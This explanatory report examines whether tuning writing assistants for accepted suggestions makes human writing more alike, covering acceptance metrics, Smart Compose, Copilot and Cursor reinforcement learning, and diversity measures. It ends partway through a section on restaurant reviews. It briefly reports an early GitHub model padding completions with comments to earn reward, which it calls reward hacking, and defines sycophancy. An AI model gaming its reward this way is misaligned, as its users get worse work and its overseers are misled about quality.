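# Optimizing writing assistants for accepted suggestions, and whether it makes human writing more alike

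## What writing assistants suggest, and how sameness in writing is measured

A writing assistant is software that helps a person write. *A Design Space for Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants* (Lee, Gero and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for everything from checking spelling to generating ideas. Email programs, word processors and web browsers now include assistants that offer wording. A suggestion is a piece of text that an assistant offers and the writer can accept, change or ignore. Makers of writing assistants often judge them by how many suggestions users accept, and critics worry that assistants designed to get suggestions accepted make people's writing more alike.

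Homogenization means that texts by different writers become more similar to one another than they would have been without the assistant. The comparison with unassisted writing matters because people who apply for the same job write similar letters anyway. Homogenization is not necessarily bad. Correcting spelling makes texts more alike, for example, and few readers would object. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, point out that shared conventions can make writing clearer and reduce errors.

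### Four forms of help

The most familiar kind of suggestion is the completion, a few words shown in grey that would continue the sentence a person is typing. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does this for email. It uses the subject line, the message the user is answering and the date, which lets it suggest a new year's greeting at the right time of year.

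An editor can log which suggested words a writer accepted and when, but editors differ in how they offer suggestions and how writers accept them. In the editor that Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) built for *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, writers press Tab to accept a phrase, press Escape to reject it, or keep typing without accepting it. The editor in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) let people accept a suggestion one word at a time. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, used a platform where writers have to ask for help and then see a menu of five continuations. The acceptance rate, the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown, therefore means something different in each. People who have just asked for a suggestion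 are presumably readier to accept one, and people who type past grey text may never have read it.

Some programs offer ready-made replies, which *Who Wrote this?* (2022) defines as short, complete and plausible responses that save the user time. Google's version, which Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Smart Reply*, let people answer an email with one tap on a phone. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a system in which one model estimates whether the message calls for a short answer. If it does, another model scores the entries in a fixed set of responses, and a final step picks typically three that differ, including a refusal if the other two say yes. This gives each user a choice, but many users can still draw on the same list. Acceptance is again easy to log, though tapping to send a reply commits the writer to more than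 tapping to insert it for editing.

With a rewrite, the writer submits a whole passage and gets back a new version. The request can be as loose as "Rephrase the following text", or it can ask for concision or formality; *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) lists a dozen such prompts. It is much less clear what counts as accepting a rewrite. If the writer pastes the new version into the document, restores two of the old sentences, deletes a third and asks for another pass, a log might record one click on a "replace" button. If the writer only retypes the one good phrase, it might record nothing. A more useful measure is the number of retained characters, which are accepted characters still in the text after the writer has gone on editing. This measure still leaves out cases where the writer borrows the structure of a sentence but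 changes all its words.

Feedback on a draft may not include wording to insert. The assistant might comment that the second paragraph repeats the first, leaving the writer to decide what to do about it. Researchers then have to infer uptake from later edits, and their rules for doing so differ. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) counts uptake when an edit follows the feedback. *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026) compares the two drafts. It selects sentences in the new draft whose similarity to every sentence in the old one is below 0.95, and software then matches them to the suggestions. If a student reads the comment about repetition and fixes a typo, that counts as uptake under the first rule but probably not under the second. Neither rule distinguishes a student who decides the comment is wrong and leaves the paragraph alone from one who never read it.

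Lee and colleagues distinguish between writers who select an output, those who edit it, and those who use it as inspiration for their own words. Only selection can be recorded clearly, and a writer may select a suggestion without approving of it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) uses the term "default positioning" for the habit of accepting a suggestion as a starting point to modify. Products also combine different forms of suggestion. The email tool in *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) first suggests sentences, then offers an optional pass over the whole message.

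### Where the wording comes from

Most current writing assistants run on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word). After "Thanks for", it might give "your" a probability of 0.5, "the" 0.3 and "letting" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.1 over the rest of its vocabulary.

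The system scores a longer phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its words. If "help" has a probability of 0.4 after "Thanks for your", then "your help" scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If "update" has a probability of 0.5 after "Thanks for the", then "the update" scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. There are too many phrases to score them all, so Smart Compose keeps a short list of the best candidates, extends each with its most likely next words, drops the weakest and repeats until the phrases end. It shows only the top phrase, and only if its score clears a confidence threshold, the estimated probability below which an assistant shows no suggestion. Because each extra word lowers the score, the system adjusts for length before applying the threshold. Otherwise long phrases would almost never appear.

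The probabilities reflect what people have written in similar contexts, so the likeliest continuation is usually a common one. A system that always shows the likeliest phrase will also show the same phrase to everyone in the same context. Designers can vary the suggestions by having the system draw words at random according to their probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely words, with lower temperatures favoring them more. For example, if three words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each number and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

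A model that predicts text well may still answer requests badly, so developers usually add preference training, which adjusts the model to produce the kind of answer people rated higher. In a common version, raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. Sourati and colleagues stress that the preferences of a limited set of raters shape the answers everyone else gets.

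After this training, the model's probabilities no longer simply estimate what a person would write next. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to begin a cover letter in either of two ways, and 60 out of 100 raters prefer the plainer opening. If the only aim of training is the highest average score, the best policy is to produce the plainer opening every time, rather than 60 percent of the time. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which limits this narrowing, but how much remains in a given model has to be measured.

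### Three things that "diversity" can mean

An assistant can change how varied the words are within one text, how similar texts by different writers are, and how much one group's writing differs from another's. These can move in opposite directions, so it matters which one a researcher has measured.

Lexical diversity is the variety of words within a text or a set of texts. Its simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio is 4/5 = 0.8. If the sentence continues "and the dog saw the cat", the ratio falls to 5/11, or 0.45, although the style has hardly changed. Longer texts repeat more words, so *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) warns against comparing such scores without accounting for length. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like"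 lexical diversity?* (2025) lists dimensions besides repetition, such as how evenly a text uses its words and how far apart repeated words are.

Researchers often compare texts by different writers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts close together when they are similar in meaning or style. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose three writers' texts have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). A standard measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity. Because every embedding in this example has length one, we can calculate it by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. The three pairs have similarities of 0.6, 0 and 0.8, which average 0.47. Now suppose that with an assistant the same people would have produced texts with the embeddings (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8). The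 similarities would be 0.96, 0.96 and 1, and the average would rise to 0.97.

Padmakumar and He build their homogenization score in this way, with other measures of similarity in place of the cosine. For an essay *d* in the set $D_t$ of essays on topic *t*,

$$\text{hom}(d \mid t) = \frac{1}{|D_t| - 1} \sum_{d' \in D_t,\, d' \neq d} \text{sim}(d, d').$$

The restriction to one topic matters because, without it, people who happened to choose the same subject would appear to write in the same way. The choice of embedding model matters too, since one may place texts by meaning and another by style. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) offers software with 22 embedding-based measures because the field has no standard one.

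Another approach gives each text a single style score and measures how widely the scores spread. Sourati and colleagues compute the score by averaging five features, including the type-token ratio and the typical distance between grammatically linked words. The measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. Scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have the same mean but a variance of about 0.007. A drop like this means the texts have become more alike on this score, though two texts can have equal scores without sharing a word.

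Variety within each text can rise while the texts become more alike, so measuring each text separately can miss the convergence. In an invented example, two people decline a dinner invitation. One writes "No no can't, sorry, sorry, next week?" and the other writes "Ah pity, really really pity, I'm away." Each message has seven words, five of them different, so its type-token ratio (different words divided by total words) is 0.71. The messages have no words in common, so the ratio for the pair is 10/14, also 0.71. An assistant then rewrites them as "Unfortunately I am unavailable, but thank you" and "Unfortunately I am away, but thank you." Neither message now repeats a word, so each ratio rises to 1. But the messages share six of their seven words, so the ratio for the pair falls to 8/14, or 0.57.

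Differences within groups and differences between groups need to be measured separately. Suppose two writers from one culture score 2 and 4 on a measure of formality, and two from another culture score 6 and 8. The group means are 3 and 7. The variance of all four scores is 5, of which 1 comes from differences within the groups and 4 from the difference between them. If each writer moved to their own group's mean, the scores would be 3, 3, 7 and 7. Writers within each culture would be identical, but the gap between the cultures would be unchanged. If the first group instead adopted the second group's habits, the scores would be 6, 8, 6 and 8, which would eliminate the gap without reducing the variety within each group. The gap would also disappear if the second group moved to the first, so showing whose norms prevail requires measuring which group moved as well as the gap between them.

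### From acceptance to sameness

The argument that optimizing writing assistants for accepted suggestions makes human writing more alike combines five claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Makers tune assistants toward acceptance. It serves as a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and that they optimize in place of the thing they want, which is useful help.
2. Acceptance rewards bland suggestions, meaning wording that is common in its context and commits the writer to little. A related claim holds that ratings reward typical text and sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism.
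3. Suggestions change what a person writes. If people accepted only the words they were about to type, an assistant would save keystrokes and leave the text as it was.
4. Different people's texts change in the same direction, so that they come to resemble one another.
5. The texts converge on the norms of a majority culture, and writers from elsewhere have further to move.

Most experiments on homogenization used assistants that were not trained on logs of accepted suggestions. Such experiments can show that assisted texts become more alike without showing whether optimizing for acceptance contributes to it.

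## How systems are tuned so that suggestions are accepted

The companies that have disclosed most about whether they tune assistants toward acceptance make tools for programmers. Code completion works much like email completion. Acceptance rates are calculated the same way for both, and makers can raise them in the same ways without giving anyone more help. But programmers can run their code to find out whether a suggestion works, which gives makers a check on acceptance that they don't have for a condolence letter. Programmers also tend to want their code to look like the rest of the project, so a tool that makes code more uniform may be useful to them. Evidence from code can therefore show how makers tune assistants, but not whether uniform prose is a loss.

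### Why makers adopted the acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown, and software can log both without asking users anything. The best-known evidence that this rate is related to perceived productivity comes from *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) by Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, who worked on GitHub Copilot, a widely used code completion tool. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying out Copilot and matched 2,047 replies to four weeks of usage logs. Users rated their agreement with twelve statements, such as that they completed tasks faster with Copilot, and the researchers averaged these ratings to score perceived productivity. The acceptance rate correlated with this score at 0.24, the highest of all the measures they tried.

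Some measures that seem more sensible had weaker correlations. Accepted characters per hour had a correlation of 0.16. The share of accepted completions still unchanged after 30 seconds had a correlation of only 0.06, and the correlation for the share unchanged after ten minutes was zero. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that programmers value a suggestion they can tinker with, even if they rewrite it, at least as much as a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes.

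Those numbers overstate the case against measuring what users keep. The share of *accepted* completions that survive does not reflect how often a user accepts a suggestion. Dividing the number of completions that survive 30 seconds with only modest changes by the number *shown* gives a measure with a correlation of 0.23, practically the same as for acceptance. A correlation of 0.24 is also low, accounting for only about 6 percent of the variation in the score (0.24 squared). The score itself measures how productive people felt, and Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster.

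They advised against using acceptance rate as the only measure of quality. Among other things, they worried that a maker who watches a single average will favor the most common programming languages, natural languages and locations, and give everyone else worse suggestions. They recommended checking each group separately before releasing a change. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025), the company nevertheless aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with the original Copilot.

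### Gmail Smart Compose, step by step

The best-documented case in prose is Google's Smart Compose, whose designers, Chen and colleagues, described it in 2019. They tuned it to offer acceptable phrases without training the language model on accepted suggestions. As a first step, the team collected about eight billion English emails, removed greetings and sign-offs, and replaced personal names and rare words with placeholders. They trained the model on 80 percent of these messages to predict the next word, giving the highest possible probability to the words people had written. The vocabulary held the 50,000 most frequent words, so this model could never suggest a rarer one.

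When someone types, the system searches for likely phrases (a procedure called beam search) and gives each one a confidence score, the logarithm of its probability adjusted for its length. In the usual form of this adjustment, for a phrase of *n* words,

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid \text{context}, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

In the earlier example, "your help" has a probability of 0.20 after "Thanks for". Averaging the log probabilities of its two words and converting back gives the square root of 0.20, or about 0.45 per word. The phrase would therefore clear a threshold of 0.4 per word, although its raw probability would not.

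Google chose the threshold by deciding how often it wanted suggestions to appear. To show one at a tenth of all opportunities, a designer could score the suggestions at 1,000 typical opportunities and set the threshold at the hundredth-highest score. If the designer shows suggestions at only 2 percent of opportunities, only the most predictable phrases remain, and writers will presumably accept a larger share of them.

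To compare models before releasing them, Chen and colleagues used a measure called ExactMatch. A suggestion of *N* words counts as a match if it is identical to the next *N* words of the email the person wrote. They adjusted each model's threshold so that all the models made suggestions equally often. For one of the smaller models, 85 percent of one-word suggestions matched, compared with 52 percent of two-word suggestions and 32 percent of five-word suggestions. A much larger model raised the five-word figure to 44 percent, but the average over all lengths rose by less than one percentage point because most suggestions are short. Google put a smaller, faster model into Gmail because the system needed to respond to almost every keystroke within 60 milliseconds.

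ExactMatch matters here because a system that scored perfectly on it would save typing without changing the text. A system could score perfectly on click-through rate, which is another name for the acceptance rate, and still change the text. If someone about to type "I'd love to" sees "I would be happy to" and presses Tab, the suggestion is a miss under ExactMatch but a success under click-through rate. In cases like this an assistant can change what people write, and a maker who looks only at acceptance can't distinguish them from cases where it only saved typing.

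Smart Compose also has a personal side, which complicates the story that acceptance favors sameness. For each user, Google trains a small model on the person's sent mail from the past few months. At every step of the search, the system blends its probabilities with those of the global model:

$$P_{\text{final}} = \alpha P_{\text{personal}} + (1-\alpha)P_{\text{global}}.$$

In tests on real users' mail, ExactMatch was highest when the personal model's weight, α, was 0.4. Blending the personal and global models makes a writer's habitual phrases more likely to be suggested, but a common phrase can still rank above a strong habit. For example, a hypothetical writer likes to say "Thanks heaps". After "Thanks", the personal model gives "heaps" a probability of 0.5 and "so" 0.05, while the global model gives them 0.01 and 0.4. With α = 0.4, "heaps" gets 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.21 and "so" gets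 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.26, so "so" ranks higher. At α = 0.5, the order reverses.

After the personal model launched, Chen and colleagues observed relative gains of around 6 percent in click-through rate and 10 percent in ExactMatch. (A 6 percent relative gain would raise a rate of 20 percent to 21.2 percent.) In the one large prose system with published figures, a change that made suggestions more individual also led people to accept more of them. But a person's sent mail includes the phrases they accepted from Smart Compose, and unless Google filters these out, the personal model will gradually learn them as the person's own.

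Some of the pressure toward common phrases in Google's Smart Compose comes from concerns about privacy and gender bias rather than acceptance. To protect privacy, Google checked that the model had memorized only phrases that many users share. The designers also removed every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun, after the model proposed meeting "him" when an email mentioned an investor and "her" when it mentioned a nurse. If Smart Compose turns out to make emails more alike, these decisions may be part of the reason.

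### Training directly on accepts and rejects

Makers can also adjust the model itself according to what users do with its suggestions. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts toward those with higher rewards. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the clearest commercial case. Cursor is a code editor, and its Tab feature suggests edits. The company sends a revised model to users, collects their reactions, trains on them and repeats the cycle. Getting from a new version to the data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours.

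They explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore gets more reward on average if it shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 percent. A designer who wants a different cutoff *c* can use rewards of 1 − *c* for an accepted suggestion and −*c* for a rejected one. The rewards determine the threshold, so nobody has to program it separately. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

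The new Tab model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and users would accept 32 percent of them, which is again about 25. The rate rose almost entirely because the new model leaves out suggestions that users would have rejected.

GitHub reports similar figures for the three 2025 updates to its next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes to existing code. The last column of this table multiplies the published changes together, assuming each is relative to the version before it.

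| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next edit suggestions, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| Next edit suggestions, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| Next edit suggestions, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |

In November the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter while the number of accepted suggestions apparently fell, so the rate alone would greatly overstate how much more help programmers got. The update may still have been worthwhile, because programmers had complained of too many interruptions, and they hid suggestions about 26 percent less often after it.

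GitHub also optimizes this feature for acceptance by using it partly to choose which version to release, even if no user's Tab press enters the training. During training, a large language model grades the suggestions. GitHub then tries the most promising versions on a small share of real requests and looks at how often suggestions are accepted or hidden before deciding what to release. It tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 before one was good enough to replace the May version.

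### Why short suggestions do well, and what makers tried instead

Developers can raise the acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions or shorter ones. Suppose two assistants each offer 100 suggestions. One offers single words, and writers accept 60, for a rate of 60 percent and 60 words of text. The other offers six-word phrases, and writers accept 25, for a rate of 25 percent and 150 words. A developer who goes by the rate will choose the one-word assistant, although the other supplied two and a half times as many words.

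Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that a maker could raise the acceptance rate without changing the text by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the two parts one after the other. Suppose an assistant shows 100 writers a six-word suggestion each, and 25 accept. It could instead show the first three words, and offer the next three only to writers who accept. If the same 25 people accept both halves, the assistant has shown 125 suggestions, of which writers accepted 50. The rate has risen from 25 to 40 percent, but the writers have the same 150 words.

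GitHub acknowledged the problem in 2025, writing that a heavy focus on acceptance could favor "a high volume of simple and short suggestions." It began to optimize for retained characters as well. In the example above, if writers keep all the words they accept from the one-word assistant but only half of those they accept from the phrase assistant, the first leaves 60 words in the text and the second leaves 75. The phrase assistant still leads, but by much less than it does in accepted words. Copilot's new model improved both acceptance and retention, raising accepted and retained characters by 20 percent and the acceptance rate by 12 percent.

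An early version of the model that GitHub trained with reinforcement learning wrote completions that were too long and filled them with comments, the notes that explain a program to human readers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. GitHub then penalized unnecessary comments. It has not published the formula for the early reward, so it is unclear whether the model behaved this way because the reward counted characters. Comments have no effect when a program runs, so programmers presumably have less reason to delete them. The equivalent in prose might be a polite but unnecessary sentence that writers don't bother to delete.

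A different substitute came from Codeium, a competitor of Copilot. In *The Golden Metrics*, Nick proposes characters per opportunity, the number of accepted characters divided by the number of moments at which the assistant could have suggested something. It is the product of how often the assistant tries to make a suggestion, how often the suggestion reaches the screen in time, how often users accept it and how long it is. An assistant can't improve this score by showing fewer suggestions just to raise its acceptance rate, because moments without a suggestion still count in the denominator. Codeium's own figures were 1.78 characters per opportunity at the end of a line and 0.30 in the middle. Programmers accept mid-line suggestions less often, and Nick accuses other makers of leaving such suggestions out to protect their acceptance rates. This claim about their motives deserves some caution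 because it comes from a competitor.

Nick also claims that nobody can game the new measure, which seems too strong. It counts characters even if the user deletes them a second after accepting them, and padding of the kind GitHub ran into would raise it. The tool's maker had publicly rejected the acceptance rate, but the same article recommends keeping it as a second target and giving up a little of the value the new measure is meant to capture in return for a large rise in acceptance, because people enjoy pressing Tab and think better of a tool that often lets them do it.

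### Learning from speed, backspaces and thanks

If the purpose of a completion is to save time, a maker could reward the time saved. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, tried this at Meta. For a suggestion of *L* characters, their reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system shows nothing} \\ (1-\alpha)L - \beta & \text{if the user accepts} \\ -\alpha L - \beta & \text{if the user ignores it.} \end{cases}$$

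Here α is the time it takes to read a character and β the time lost in moving the eyes, both as fractions of the time it takes to write a character. The researchers first estimated these at 40/521 and 60/521. A six-letter suggestion then saves the time it takes to write about 5.4 characters if the user accepts it, and loses the time it takes to write about 0.6 if not. Considered on its own, a suggestion of *L* letters is worth showing if its chance of acceptance exceeds α + β/*L*, which is only about 10 percent for six letters and below 9 percent for twelve. Rewarding speed therefore favors long and frequent suggestions, while maximizing the acceptance rate favors short and infrequent ones.

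Reinforcement learning could in principle improve on a fixed threshold by looking ahead. After "th", for instance, a system might do better to wait one more letter to see whether the word is "this" or "they". Chitnis and colleagues tested this with a simulated ideal user who never mistypes and accepts every correct suggestion. The best learned system averaged a reward of 9.37 per sentence, against 9.27 for a simple threshold, a difference within the margin of error. They also worked out that looking ahead would help only if reading suggestions were much more of a burden than they later measured.

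For that measurement, nine people typed 42 sentences with and without suggestions. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50, and longer suggestions took no more time than short ones. When the researchers included these small delays in the reward, the best threshold was zero, meaning the system should show its top guess at every keystroke, however unlikely. Earlier research on typing had found that people dislike this, but often like suggestions that slow them down. Chitnis and colleagues therefore advised against making speed the only goal.

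Backspaces are another signal that requires no extra effort from the user. In *X2T*, Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022) built a typing interface for people who cannot use a keyboard and instead select words by eye gaze or through a brain implant. The reward is 0 if the user deletes the word the interface chose and 1 otherwise. A model learns to predict this reward, and the interface multiplies the predicted reward for each word by the word's probability under the original, unadapted system. Suppose the original system gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the model predicts that the user would keep the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.9. The products are 0.18 and 0.36, so the interface now chooses the second word two times out of three.

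The method improved accuracy for 10 of 12 people who typed by gaze. In a pilot with one person who had a brain implant, accuracy was 61 percent, against 46 percent for the original system. It helped that every trial had a right answer, because the researchers told the gaze participants which word to select, and that their backspaces were correct 98.6 percent of the time. Someone writing a letter may delete a good suggestion because they have thought of another way to begin. Training a prose assistant on deletions would therefore mix the assistant's mistakes with the writer's changes of mind.

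Learning from reactions does not have to push everyone toward an average. Gao and colleagues also trained versions of the interface on handwriting samples from single individuals. One version recognized 99.5 percent of its own user's characters but no more than 3.3 percent of those of three other people, because it had learned only from that user's reactions. Cursor, by contrast, trains a single model on reactions from all its users. Whether a maker pools its users' logs may matter as much as which signal it uses.

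The learning system adapted to its users, and they seem to have adapted to it. It did worse on recordings of people looking at the original interface than with people using the learning system live, which suggests that the live users had changed how they looked at the screen. This is at most a hint that writers might adapt to a completion system too, because these users adapted their eye movements, not their wording.

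*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports 127 simulations of up to a year in which small language models kept learning from reactions. In most simulations, a model attempted shopping tasks for a simulated customer during the day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had marked as successful. When the judge knew the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. One judge that had only the customer's words to go on mistook polite farewells, such as "thanks for trying", for satisfaction. Three of the five runs with this judge collapsed to scores of 3 or below after the first night, because the models had trained on their own failures.

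An improved judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the runs that learned from true outcomes for two weeks, then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Their lessons were still nearly all correct, but they had only about two a day, compared with about twenty in the true-outcome runs. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

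In a second set of simulations, the models worked in customer service, where customers could not see whether the system had made the change they asked for. In about 80 percent of the conversations the judge accepted, the assistant had failed but the customer sincerely thanked it. The larger of the two models fell from completing 23 percent of its test tasks to 4 percent. Even when training used true outcomes, it fell to 13 percent. About three quarters of its correct training examples came from airline tasks, where it already did best, and it improved somewhat on those but got worse at others. Each condition had only three runs, so this narrowing is not yet an established effect.

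None of this involved writing, and the researcher partly designed the simulated customers. Two features still seem likely to apply to prose. A person who accepts a suggested sentence for a job application cannot see how the employer will react to it, so their acceptance gives no information about that reaction. And an assistant that learns from its successes will learn mostly where it already succeeds, which for a completion system means routine phrases. Both are inferences, and testing them would require a long-running study of a prose assistant that learns from its users.

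### What makers of prose assistants have disclosed

Grammarly described its targets around March 2021, when it introduced a button for accepting several corrections at once. The company had noticed that writers nearly always accept corrections to spelling, grammar and punctuation, but accept suggestions about tone, clarity and structure less often, even when the system assigns them the same confidence. It therefore set a separate threshold for each category. Grammarly meant the button to cover suggestions "that we are pretty confident you were going to accept anyway."

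The main target was for users to accept 95 percent of the suggestions offered in bulk and not undo them later. Six weeks after launch, the figure was about 98 percent. This measure is closer to counting retained characters than to counting clicks but, like retained characters, it counts a change the writer never noticed as a success. Users clicked the button only 44 percent of the times it appeared, so the 98 percent comes from people who had already decided to trust it.

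A high acceptance target steered the feature toward spelling and punctuation, where few people object to uniformity, and away from tone, where they might. But Grammarly had developed the underlying model to decide which clarity suggestions to show in its browser extension, where an acceptance threshold would determine which stylistic advice people saw. The company also planned to learn individual preferences, such as whether someone always accepts the comma before "and" in a list.

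Much less is public about current products. No maker of a widely used prose assistant appears to have published, in 2025 or 2026, the reward it trains on or the acceptance rate it aims for. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* explains that Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses small language models to suggest words and larger ones to proofread, but the paper is about improving these models without exposing what people type. Assistants that rewrite whole passages often run on general chat models, which their makers train on ratings of answers rather than on whether users press Tab to accept a suggestion. Academic researchers have trained phrase suggestions on acceptance logs using counterfactual learning, which estimates from old logs how different suggestions would have done. Their work does not show that any company does the same.

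Companies still collect data on which suggestions people accept. According to *Product Improvement and Training Control*, customers of Superhuman (formerly Grammarly) can stop the company from training on their writing. Even if they do, it may still record the types of suggestions they accept. The company could use these records to tune thresholds by category, as Grammarly did in 2021, or just to report usage.

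## Whether acceptance rewards bland suggestions

The argument that acceptance favors bland wording is that people accept common phrases more often, for two reasons. A common phrase is more likely to be what the writer was about to type. It is also vague enough that writers with something else in mind can accept it without misrepresenting themselves. "Great" suits almost any positive restaurant review, whereas "smoky" suits only some meals. If makers keep the suggestions people accept most, they will end up offering words like "great".

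Interviews with writers partly support the idea that acceptance rewards bland suggestions. Most participants in *Reactive Writers* recalled accepting suggestions mainly because they broadly agreed with the content, and it is easier to agree with a phrase that commits the writer to little. But participants also often accepted suggestions because the prose seemed well formed, and one admired it as "very superior writing". Writers could accept an unusual phrase for the same reason, so acceptance rates are needed to tell whether bland or unusual wording is accepted more often.

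### A model with four words

Suppose that many people are describing a meal, and each uses one of four adjectives. Without an assistant, 40 percent would write "great", 25 percent "fine", 20 percent "tasty" and 15 percent "superb". The chance that two randomly chosen writers use the same word is the sum of the squared shares:

$$0.40^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.285.$$

Now suppose an assistant suggests "great" to everyone. The 40 percent who would have written it anyway accept, and so do 30 percent of the others. The acceptance rate is 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 58 percent, and the chance that two writers use the same word rises to 39.8 percent.

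More generally, if a share *p* of writers would have used the word anyway and a share *t* of the others take it, the acceptance rate is

$$a = p + (1-p)\,t.$$

If *t* were the same for every word, the most common word would always be accepted most often, because it has the largest *p*. But a rarer word can be accepted more often if enough of the other writers take it. The *p* for "superb" is 25 percentage points lower than for "great", yet "superb" has the higher acceptance once about 51 percent of the others take it. If 60 percent do, its acceptance reaches 66 percent. A maker who maximizes acceptance would then offer everyone the vivid "superb", and the chance of a match would be 47.8 percent, higher than with the bland "great".

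| What the assistant offers | great | fine | tasty | superb | Acceptance rate | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% | – | 28.5% |
| "Great"; 30% of the others take it | 58% | 17.5% | 14% | 10.5% | 58% | 39.8% |
| "Superb"; 60% of the others take it | 16% | 10% | 8% | 66% | 66% | 47.8% |
| "Superb"; 20% of the others take it | 32% | 20% | 16% | 32% | 32% | 27.0% |
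| Each writer's own word | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 100% | 28.5% |

Two writers who get the same suggestion will use the same word if both accept it, or if both decline it and happen to choose the same alternative. Once most people accept the suggestion, their texts become more alike whether the word is bland or vivid.

A shared suggestion can also make writing slightly more varied. If only 20 percent of the others take "superb", the chance of a match falls to 27.0 percent, because the suggestion moves a few people from common words to a rare one. Variety increases as long as fewer than about 27 percent of the others take the suggestion. But a maker who chooses suggestions by acceptance rate would drop "superb" in the 20 percent case, since its rate would be 32 percent, compared with 58 percent for "great".

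If a system always suggested the word the writer was about to use, the writer would accept every suggestion and the writing would not change. No system can do that reliably, although the personal model in Smart Compose is a step toward it. Ignored suggestions may also help a system predict what a writer wants to say. *Enhancing AI Assisted Writing with One-Shot Implicit Negative Feedback* (2024) describes a system that treats a user's decision to skip a menu of ready-made replies as a clue to what the user does not want to say, and uses that clue when drafting a reply. In tests with simulated users, this improved the system's success at producing the right intent by up to 89 percent.

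A suggestion that fits the writer is not necessarily distinctive, though. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes an assistant that adapted to a graduate-school personal statement and offered phrases such as "it resonates with my passion for pushing boundaries". The phrase matched the writer's style and needed little rewriting, but many other applicants could have written it.

Common wording has less of an advantage in longer suggestions. Suppose 2 percent of writers would have typed one six-word phrase and 0.1 percent would have typed another. The more common phrase then starts less than two percentage points ahead, and acceptance depends almost entirely on how many of the other writers like each phrase. The pressure toward common wording should therefore be strongest for single-word suggestions. A developer can bring that pressure back by shortening suggestions, which optimizing for acceptance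 encourages, as GitHub found with code.

### What restaurant reviewers accepted

In *Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases*, Arnold, Chang and Kalai (2017) trained a system to suggest phrases that people accept rather than phrases they were likely to write. They suspected that the two differ. At the start of a review, "I love this place" is a good prediction, but a writer who hadn't thought of "This was truly a wonderful experience" might prefer it.

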